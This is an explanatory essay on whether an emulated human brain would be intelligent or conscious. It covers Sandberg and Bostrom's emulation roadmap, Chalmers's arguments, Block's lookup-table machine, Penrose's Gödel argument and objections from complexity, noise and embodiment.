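# Would an emulated human brain be sapient, and what would it tell us about intelligence?

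## What is a brain emulation, and what would make one sapient?

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies the internal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain would. Whole brain emulation, informally called "mind uploading", is the proposal to model an entire brain this way, usually a particular person's. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. Nobody has come near doing this with a human brain, and the existing models of worm, fly and mouse nervous systems are partial. The idea interests neuroscientists as the end point of their efforts to model neurons and circuits, and philosophers because a working emulation would bear on the old dispute over whether a mind that can reason, understand and perhaps feel needs a living brain.

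Much of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that followed a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The participants worked in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning and nanotechnology. They deliberately set aside consciousness and personal identity to concentrate on what it would take to build an emulation.

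### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another by reproducing the second computer's low-level functions. An emulator of a 1970s games console keeps a copy of the console's memory and carries out its processor's instructions one by one, so the games run unchanged. It doesn't simulate the console's voltages or transistors, because the games depend only on what the chips do with stored bits.

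Sandberg and Bostrom carry this usage over to brains. A simulation, in their terms, mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They give a stricter version in a footnote. Suppose a system S has a state x, which changes from moment to moment under a rule f that takes in the current state and any input I. A second rule, g, turns the state into an output O:

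xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, Iₜ) and Oₜ = g(xₜ)

A second system, T, has its own state X and its own rules F and G. T simulates S if, from nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs. T emulates S if it simulates S and F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Suppose an old calculating machine multiplies 6 by 4 by adding 6 to a running total four times. Its state is a pair of numbers, the total and the number of additions left, and it passes through (0, 4), (6, 3), (12, 2), (18, 1) and (24, 0). A program that has a modern processor multiply the numbers directly and prints 24 only simulates the machine. A program that steps through the same five states emulates it, even if it stores the numbers as binary digits instead of on toothed wheels. If the machine and the emulation both jam after two additions, both show 12,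 but the simulation has no corresponding point at which it could jam.

The strict definition is hard to apply to brains because they may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies no longer resemble each other, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. They suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated person would then have to make choices that the original might have made, but not necessarily the same ones.

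Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, while an emulation would either retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. They also define a "minimal brain emulation" by features such as how accurately a model reproduces the wiring, the types of cell and the way connections change with experience. A model that meets this minimum is only a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

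### Can a computer reproduce what a brain does?

The case for thinking so starts from Alan Turing's idealised computer, the Turing machine, which applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a common formulation of the thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, or roughly anything a definite step-by-step procedure can work out. Because the thesis is about procedures, it implies nothing about neurons.

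Emulation needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is much stronger than the ordinary Church-Turing thesis. Sandberg and Bostrom state it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every physically computable function. If brain activity is such a function, a Turing machine could compute it, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) state the thesis in terms of simulation. Given a system's starting conditions and the relevant physical laws, a Turing machine could in principle simulate the system's evolution to any desired accuracy.

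The mathematical thesis leaves open whether what the brain does is computable. Some people skip the physical thesis and mistakenly conclude, from the mathematical thesis and the premise that the brain is a mechanism, that the mind is a computer, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, calls this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy, a name borrowed from the philosopher Jack Copeland, and finds what may be the earliest example in John von Neumann. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes a modest and a bold version of the physical thesis. His arguments are compatible with the modest version, that a Turing machine can compute any function a physical system computes. He finds the bold version, that everything a physical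 system does is computable in this way, unconvincing.

On the softer standard, an emulation requires only that the brain can be approximated down to the level of its own noise, not that the bold version holds for all of nature. Whether the brain can be approximated this way remains an empirical question. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the mainstream view is that the brain is a classical system that standard numerical methods can in principle handle. In support, they cite Max Tegmark's calculation that delicate quantum states in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant neural events take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that consciousness depends on physics that no Turing machine can compute. Another doubt comes from Hava Siegelmann's work on idealised analogue networks, which can compute functions beyond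 any Turing machine if their connection strengths are infinitely precise. This would matter in a brain only if the extra precision survived the noise.

### How much detail?

Every practical emulation leaves something out, so its success depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for the existence of a level below which simpler rules can replace the detailed workings without changing what the brain does. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom because lasers have this property. Turbulent fluids lack it, so large-scale predictions fail unless the model includes the small scale too. Brains may or may not have it. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes alter an animal's sensory decision, which shows that small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour, but not that they usually do. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole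 brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked scale separation.

They adapt an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, a workshop participant, to say where the cut-off might lie. Each level from 4 to 10 includes the detail of the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, joined as they are across the species |
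| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
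| 8. States of protein complexes | How protein units fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

A level 1 model would need little computing power, but to write one a programmer would have to know what each part of the brain computes. The computing demands of a level 11 model may be impossible to meet, and quantum limits on scanning may be an even greater obstacle.

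In an informal poll of a small group in 2007, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Fiala reasoned that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computations. Others put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9 until researchers learned what they could safely leave out. The poll is therefore weak evidence. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question. Their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole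 circuits respond).

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also have a numbered scale of success criteria, which is easy to confuse with their numbered levels of detail. The first criteria cover data: a parts list (1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a database that combines them (2). None of these is an emulation. Criterion 3 requires a running model that produces basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. Criterion 4 requires the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, but the emulation need not match any particular individual. An emulation that meets criterion 5 resembles one individual's brain more than any other and keeps most of that individual's memories and skills. If the original were an animal, people who knew it should recognise the emulation.

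Three criteria then share the number 6:

- 6a: the emulation can fill a human social role, for example by doing every task in some job. In the limit, outsiders who knew the original could not tell which of the two was answering them.
- 6b: the emulation has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had.
- 6c: the emulation is a continuation of the original person, so that someone facing the procedure would have reason to care about the emulation's future as their own.

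Sandberg and Bostrom write that it is not obvious how criteria 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would go toward meeting them. Observers could check 4, 5 and 6a by comparing the emulation's behavior with that of human beings, but this would not directly settle 6b. Criterion 6c can remain open even when all the others are met, since an exact material copy of a brain appears to meet every criterion except possibly 6c.

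### What the project assumes

Most of the assumptions behind the roadmap concern behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom set them out as follows:

- Computability: a Turing machine can compute brain activity, or whatever it cannot compute makes no functional difference to behaviour.
- Scale separation: a database of the brain at some level between the atom and the whole organ is enough to meet one or more of the higher criteria.
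- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people could really build can run the result.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, not the whole body.

They add that builders would need to know the brain's parts and how those parts interact, but would not need to understand the brain completely. Building emulations would test many of these assumptions, because a false one should cause a mismatch between the model and the animal.

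Criterion 6b also requires multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success at emulating brains would be persuasive evidence for it. This step is more contestable than the others because apparent success would consist of behaviour, including what the emulation said about its own experience.

### What "sapient" can mean

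Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. They distinguish it from sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain. The distinction is useful but slightly imprecise, because "self-awareness" can describe a capacity of either kind. Chandaria and colleagues point out that even if a system modeled itself as distinct from the rest of the world, we could still ask whether having that self-knowledge feels like anything.

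Intelligence, in the behavioural sense, is the easiest part of sapience to define. Seth defines it by what a system can do, using the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An ant that learns its way home across a desert has some intelligence by this definition. An emulation that met criterion 4 would be as intelligent as a human being, regardless of its other properties.

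A system is conscious, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from access consciousness, which requires only that information be available to a system for reasoning, report and action. Phenomenal consciousness is conceptually distinct from intelligence, though Seth allows that some forms of one may depend on the other in practice.

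It is less clear whether understanding is part of intelligence. As Seth remarks, computers play chess without a humanlike understanding of the game. This could mean that they lack further abilities, such as explaining a move to a beginner, in which case understanding is just more intelligence. Others take it to mean that the positions signify nothing to the machine, however well it plays or explains, so no set of abilities is enough for understanding. A brain emulation differs from a chess program because it copies the processes by which a particular person understands things. The dispute is over whether running those processes in software produces understanding or only a detailed model of it.

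### Functionalism and biological naturalism

Much of the disagreement about emulated minds goes back to two views of what mental states are. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. Some pattern of nerve activity may play that role in humans, and something else could play it in a Martian made of silicon. Computational functionalists make the narrower claim that the roles that matter are computational. Someone could accept functionalism and reject this claim, for instance by holding that the role of pain essentially involves hormones and the regulation of a body.

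Biological naturalists tie consciousness to living brains. In *Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle (2000) describes it as a biological phenomenon like any other, caused by neurobiological processes and existing in the structures of the brain. Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) divides such views into two types. On Type A views, a machine could do all the information processing that a brain does and still lack consciousness, because consciousness depends on what the brain is made of. An emulation could then fully meet criteria 4, 5 and 6a but not 6b, and no experiment on its behaviour would reveal the difference. On Type B views, consciousness depends on information processing that living tissue can do and no machine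 can match. A computational functionalist could accept Type B if only living tissue can perform the right computation. If Type B is right, a digital emulation would lack some of the brain's information processing, and experimenters could in principle find out what was missing.

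## Would an emulated brain be intelligent, and what would that prove?

The best-known argument that an emulated brain would be intelligent comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. Chalmers was asking whether machines will ever far exceed human intelligence, and he needed to show first that they could equal it. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he argues roughly as follows:

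1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events or choices that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees nothing in biology or physics that makes the brain an exception.

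He gives two reasons to think people will be able to emulate it. Computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so in principle they could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. Scientists are also getting steadily better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress. The first reason shows only that emulation is possible in principle, since modeling every particle in a brain might need a computer that nobody could build. The second is an extrapolation, but a fairly modest one if "before long" can mean centuries.

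The premise that an emulation would be an AI is nearly true by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" as Sandberg and Bostrom do, for a system that behaves much as the original brain would, and he counts anything that behaves this way as intelligent.

### Why measure intelligence by behaviour?

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack consciousness, understanding or intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something). Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't require him to show it, because machines that behave like a very intelligent being will transform the world whether or not they have minds.

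This makes the argument easier to defend but narrows its conclusion, which leaves open whether the emulation would understand or experience anything.

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that intelligence can be separated from feeling so easily. If consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, a copy of the brain's wiring would not be conscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the copy might have no desires, and without desires it would do nothing on its own. It might not even have beliefs, since on many theories a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action.

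The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as its source. Employers could hire, train and reward it as they would have the original person. They would not know whether its motives were real, but they don't know this about human staff either. A commenter who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that Hanson had misread him. According to the commenter, Mandelbaum expects a copy of the wiring alone to behave differently from the person, for instance by being sluggish where the person was energetic.

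Hanson and the commenter are talking about different machines. A sluggish copy of an energetic person is a failed emulation, presumably because its builders left out something important. A copy that works as hard as the person did is intelligent in the behavioural sense, regardless of what, if anything, its motives feel like.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981) objects to using behaviour as the measure of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all circumstances, actual or hypothetical, while only one of them was intelligent.

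Block describes a machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The judge would think the machine intelligent, but it only matches strings of text, and any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

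Nobody could build this machine. If each character of a 3,000-character conversation offered just two sensible choices, the programmers would have to store 2³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block is arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but he thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. If he is right, the example may not refute a behavioural definition of intelligence.

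An emulation differs from Block's machine in how it produces answers, which is what matters to Block. If someone asks an emulated person how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase, the program works out an answer by stepping through the states that the person's brain would have passed through, so nobody has to think of the answer beforehand. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Block's lookup table only simulates a speaker, because it gives the right outputs by a different rule. If intelligence depends on internal processing, that counts in favour of the emulation, which copies the brain's processing as well as the person's behaviour.

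However, an emulator might well use small tables, for example to store how a type of ion channel responds to voltage. A programmer could in principle go further and replace each neuron with a table, then each brain region, and finally the whole brain, which would give something like Block's machine. Block's example doesn't show where along this path intelligence would disappear. An emulation at the levels most of the 2007 workshop participants favoured would stay near the start of the path, using tables only for parts that nobody considers intelligent.

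### Gödel's theorem and non-computable physics

Some critics deny that any program could match human thought, even in its outward results. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose base this claim on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of mechanical rules for proving statements. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that is true but that F cannot prove, provided F is consistent. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that G(F) is true for any consistent F, so no machine could be equivalent to the mathematician.

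Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that F can also prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but it cannot prove that F is consistent. To do better than F, the mathematician would have to see that F is consistent, and there is no reason to think that anyone could see this if F is as complicated as a human brain.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close the gap. He argued that if F captures our reasoning, then F consists of axioms we find obviously true and rules of inference we find obviously valid, so we can tell that F never proves anything false. Chalmers objects that a program simulating a brain would instead take in a statement, run through a vast number of steps and output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could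 check them by inspection.

Penrose's second argument, which most commentators missed, bears more directly on emulation. Suppose I learn, perhaps from a brain scan, that a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads me to a falsehood. So F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". I can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. But F′ now captures my reasoning, and F′ cannot prove G(F′), which is a contradiction. If this argument worked, nobody could discover which program captured their own reasoning, yet a successful emulation might let them do so.

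Chalmers finds this argument much better than the others. He thinks its error is the assumption that I know for certain that I am sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that certainty about one's own consistency by itself leads to a contradiction. If a reasoner, human or machine, can do arithmetic, draws simple inferences and knows what it believes, Gödel's method gives a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G".

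1. Suppose the reasoner believes G. Then it believes that it does not believe G, because that is what G amounts to. It also believes that it does believe G, because it knows its own beliefs. So its beliefs are inconsistent.
2. The reasoner can work this out for itself. It therefore knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe G.
3. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But this is just what G amounts to, so it now believes G.
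4. By the first step, its beliefs are inconsistent.

Penrose blamed the contradiction on the idea that a program could capture human reasoning, but none of the steps leading to it assumes that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that our mathematical reasoning may be sound, but that we cannot be certain it is.

Penrose could be right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, even if his argument from Gödel fails. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers that such a brain would still be a mechanical system, so engineers might build artificial devices that use the same processes. Chalmers could then still conclude that there will be AI, but an ordinary computer could not run a brain as software.

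Even computable quantum processes could make it infeasible to emulate a brain on a classical computer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where Penrose and his collaborator Stuart Hameroff locate the quantum effects. If each stored a single quantum bit, a classical computer would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to emulate them, which is physically impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that with so much computing power inside each cell, it is hard to see why animals would have evolved large brains, which use a lot of energy. They think it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation, and they know of no mental ability that classical computation appears unable to explain.

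Hubert Dreyfus's objection is easier to accommodate. He argued in 1972 that AI researchers were wrong to suppose that human thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. A cook who tastes a soup and reaches for the salt is probably not consulting a rule about soup. An emulation wouldn't need such a rule either, because its rules describe how neurons respond to one another. Chalmers notes that, on Dreyfus's view, the brain could still be a non-symbolic mechanical system, and an emulation would copy such a system.

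A dualist could still deny that the brain is a machine by arguing that a nonphysical mind influences its neurons. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version. He thinks that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, a program could probably reproduce its effects, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

### Complexity, chaos and noise

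Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that thought depends on the brain but deny that anyone could model a brain well enough to emulate it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they argue that no complex system can be modelled this way. In their view, averages over time and space lose essential information about the system, its behaviour depends on much more than the last step or two, and any approximation will drift from reality exponentially fast.

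Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what has been proved impossible with what no one yet knows how to do. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems. They show at most that known methods fail, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the claim that better methods will never be found. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He adds that a specialist textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

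He also asks why the model would have to be so good, since people crash cars and miss puns. A machine needs only to fall within the range of human ability, and a partial model may be enough for that.

This second reply works better as a defence of AI in general than of emulation, since Rapaport thinks that AI researchers needn't emulate the brain at all. But emulation can also be defended in other ways. Behaviour depends on the distant past because the brain stores traces of it, for example in the strengths of its synapses. A model that copies those traces can calculate what comes next from the present state and input alone. Exponential drift is what chaos produces. It would ruin an attempt to predict what a particular woman will say next Tuesday, but an emulation of her meets the softer standard if it says something she might well have said.

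Several people have argued that the brain's noise, or its use of continuous quantities, makes even this impossible. A digital computer stores each quantity to a limited number of digits, while a neuron's voltage can presumably take any value in a range. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the computer's rounding error only has to be smaller than the brain's noise. If a program stores a signal in M bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error is about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit, so 16 bits give about 96 decibels. Recordings of electrical activity in brain tissue show fluctuations of around a millivolt against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of at most about 100 to 1, or 40 decibels.

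The philosopher Corry Shores (2011) challenges this reply in *Misbehaving Machines*. He argues that noise may be useful to the brain because it lets neurons find new connection strengths by chance as they learn, and that analogue noise may do this better than digital noise. He also cites evidence that neural noise is "wild" in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's sense, meaning that extreme events come far more often than a bell curve would predict and each event influences others long afterwards.

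An emulation that used bell-curve noise could therefore go wrong. But programs can also generate noise with frequent extremes and long-lasting effects, so wild noise doesn't prevent modelling, though modellers would have to measure and copy it. Shores's own conclusion is mainly about identity. An emulation and its original might drift so far apart that they became different people, but both could still be intelligent.

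### Is there a level of detail that is enough?

A lack of scale separation would be a more serious problem, because it would make emulation hopeless in practice. Emulation might still be possible in principle, as Chalmers's appeal to microphysics implies.

Mandelbaum has good evidence against the hope that a connectome would be enough to emulate a brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. These chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate within minutes, probably without changing any of their wiring. Mandelbaum thinks it would be very surprising if the properties that matter were below the level of the neuron. Hanson answers that for decades nearly everyone who works on emulation has expected them to be there.

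Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "very likely" that an emulation would need neuromodulators and ion channels that nobody had discovered, and "somewhat likely" that it would need to track chemicals diffusing between cells. But they expected the undiscovered neuromodulators and channels to cause only minor problems, because modellers could treat them much like the known ones.

Mandelbaum's evidence shows that an emulation needs more detail than the wiring diagram, but it doesn't show that it needs every detail. For example, a drug that spreads through the whole brain may act through its average concentration, in which case a model can ignore the paths of individual molecules. Heat also sets a rough lower limit on the detail needed. Sandberg and Bostrom put the energy of random thermal motion at about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and suggest that a model can ignore smaller energy differences except in processes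 that are isolated from their surroundings or too fast for heat to disturb. A great deal of biology lies between this limit and the wiring diagram, and only experiments can show how much of it an emulation would need.

### Does an emulation need a body?

Some theories of embodied cognition hold that bodily actions such as walking and reaching are part of thinking, so a brain in a vat wouldn't think. Mandelbaum, though sceptical about emulation, doesn't regard this as a deep obstacle. The theories imply that an emulation would need certain surroundings, but they don't restrict the hardware it could run on. Anyone who could copy an entire brain could surely give the copy senses, limbs and objects to handle.

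In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, one program runs the brain, another converts its motor signals into movements of a simulated body, and a third models the surroundings and sends back sights and sounds. A robot could replace the simulated body. They expect an emulated person to need a body and surroundings of some kind, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

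Details of the body could still cause problems for an emulation. Neurons in the spinal cord learn, so an emulation that combined a particular person's brain with a generic spinal cord might spend months learning to move, like a patient in rehabilitation. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid this with little extra work, since it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. Hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals from the body also affect the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules might matter, but most of their concentrations change no faster than about once a second, which is slow compared with neural activity.

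The need for a body makes an emulation more work to build, but it doesn't rule out intelligent behaviour. An emulation that can plan a journey or comfort a friend is intelligent in the behavioural sense, even if its simulated body isn't a real one, as some embodiment theorists would say.

### The emulation as a proof of concept

These replies show that the objections are not decisive, but they don't show that the premises are true. A working emulation would be much better evidence than any of the arguments. It would be a proof of concept, and building it wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg (2013) writes in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that the builders would be copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

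Different results would bear on different assumptions.

| Outcome | What it would support | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning on a digital computer | Computability, and scale separation at the level modelled | The builders adjusted the model until it behaved well, so the copied structure did little of the work |
| It does so with only a crude model of the body | Brain-centredness | The tests were too short to reveal what the body contributes |
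| It works only after the builders add finer detail | A cut-off at a lower level than they had assumed | The extra detail brought extra adjustable numbers, which made the model easier to fit |
| It sleeps and wakes like a brain but cannot do anything sensible | Roughly correct models of neurons | The scan missed the strengths of the synapses, or the simulated body sends back garbled signals |
| It behaves normally for a day and then deteriorates | Correct models of fast processes | Slow processes are missing, such as hormone cycles or the growth of new synapses |
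| Well-funded teams keep failing with good data at every level they can afford | Doubt about scale separation or computability | Everyone has overlooked the same part of the biology |

Even the best of these outcomes would support computability only in a limited sense, because a successful emulation could not show whether all brain activity is computable or whether some is not but makes no difference to behaviour.

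Over-adjustment is also a risk. Detailed models of neurons tend to have many parameters that the data don't determine, and a team could adjust them by trial and error until the emulation said sensible things. To guard against this, the builders could set the parameters from the scan and from experiments on single cells before testing the emulation's behaviour.

Failures are harder to interpret because an emulation tests all its assumptions at once. Suppose an emulated man talks normally but forgets every conversation by the next morning. The scan may have missed the proteins that help synapses store memories. Or the scan may have been good enough, but the model leaves out the gene activity that makes memories last. Or memory may depend on processes too fine-grained for any practical model to include. His forgetting alone would not show which of these was the cause.

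Shores suggests that repeated failure to produce a mind might support the neurologist Todd Feinberg's view that no level of the brain's organisation emerges above the others, because all of them work together. Shores argues that programmers would then have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. This doesn't seem to follow, because if a model gets every neuron's response to its surroundings right, the larger patterns should appear however complex the connections are. A failure would more likely mean that the model had some of those responses wrong.

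Researchers could narrow down the causes of failure by adding biological detail to a model one layer at a time. If the errors shrink with each layer, missing detail is probably the cause. If they stay the same through several layers, researchers should check the data first and then the assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that continual failure with no other good explanation would be some evidence that the brain does something no Turing machine can. This is a weak test, since there would nearly always be another explanation to try. Although one success could show that emulation is possible, no particular failure could rule it out.

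### What would the proof add now?

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. An emulation then looked like one way to show that a machine could do serious intellectual work. AI systems built without copying a brain have now shown this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

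This also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which depends on the premise that human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain. Mathematics at this level was a reasonable example of something that was supposed to require such an emulation.

We would still learn something from an emulation, even on the narrow question of what machines can do. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal article *'It's Soon'*. His forecast implies that he didn't think it existed yet. An emulation that met Sandberg and Bostrom's fourth criterion would have the full range from the start, including abilities that nobody had thought to test.

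An emulated brain would mainly add to our knowledge of human beings, though. Claude's success shows that some computation can produce first-rate mathematics. It doesn't show that a mathematician's brain works in a way a computer could run, that neuroscientists can safely ignore the brain's molecules, or that the rest of the body matters little.

The Riemann proof doesn't even answer Penrose, because a proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and he always agreed that machines could produce those. He claimed that human mathematicians can also see truths that lie beyond any such system. An emulation of a working mathematician would be a fairer test of that claim. If it judged new axioms and unfamiliar arguments as well as the original did, Penrose would have to explain what the non-computable physics in the original's brain contributed.

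## Why think an emulated brain would be conscious?

An emulated mathematician might judge new axioms as well as the original did and still experience nothing. Many people find it hard to see how a computer chip could produce an experience such as the taste of coffee. Chalmers (2014) replies in *Mind Uploading* that nobody can see how neurons produce one either, and that "the gap is just as wide in both cases." He knows of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would let only neurons produce experience, so he thinks we should assume by default that both can.

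Ned Block imagined the population of China organised so that each person played the part of one neuron, and John Searle imagined a brain's organisation reproduced in water pipes. Both expected readers to find it absurd that such a system could feel anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as absurd that 10¹¹ neurons could feel anything, yet they do.

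The two cases are not quite equal, because each of us knows from experience that brains can be conscious, but not that chips can. The comparison removes one reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious, but doesn't give us a reason to believe it. Chalmers has a separate argument for that, in which a brain turns into a machine one neuron at a time.

### What the copy has to share with the brain

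The argument is about a system's functional organisation. Chalmers specifies this by listing the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on the parts' earlier states and on outside inputs. He leaves open what the parts are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks describing each neuron is probably enough.

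Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at this level and are in corresponding states at the same time. Without the second condition, a woman's sleeping twin might count as her isomorph, though the twin isn't sharing her experiences.

Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of conscious experiences. He means this as a law of nature. He accepts that we can imagine a silicon isomorph with no experiences, just as we can imagine a world in which relativity is false, but he argues that no such isomorph could exist in our world. Even a dualist could accept the principle, because it covers which systems have experiences but not whether those experiences are physical.

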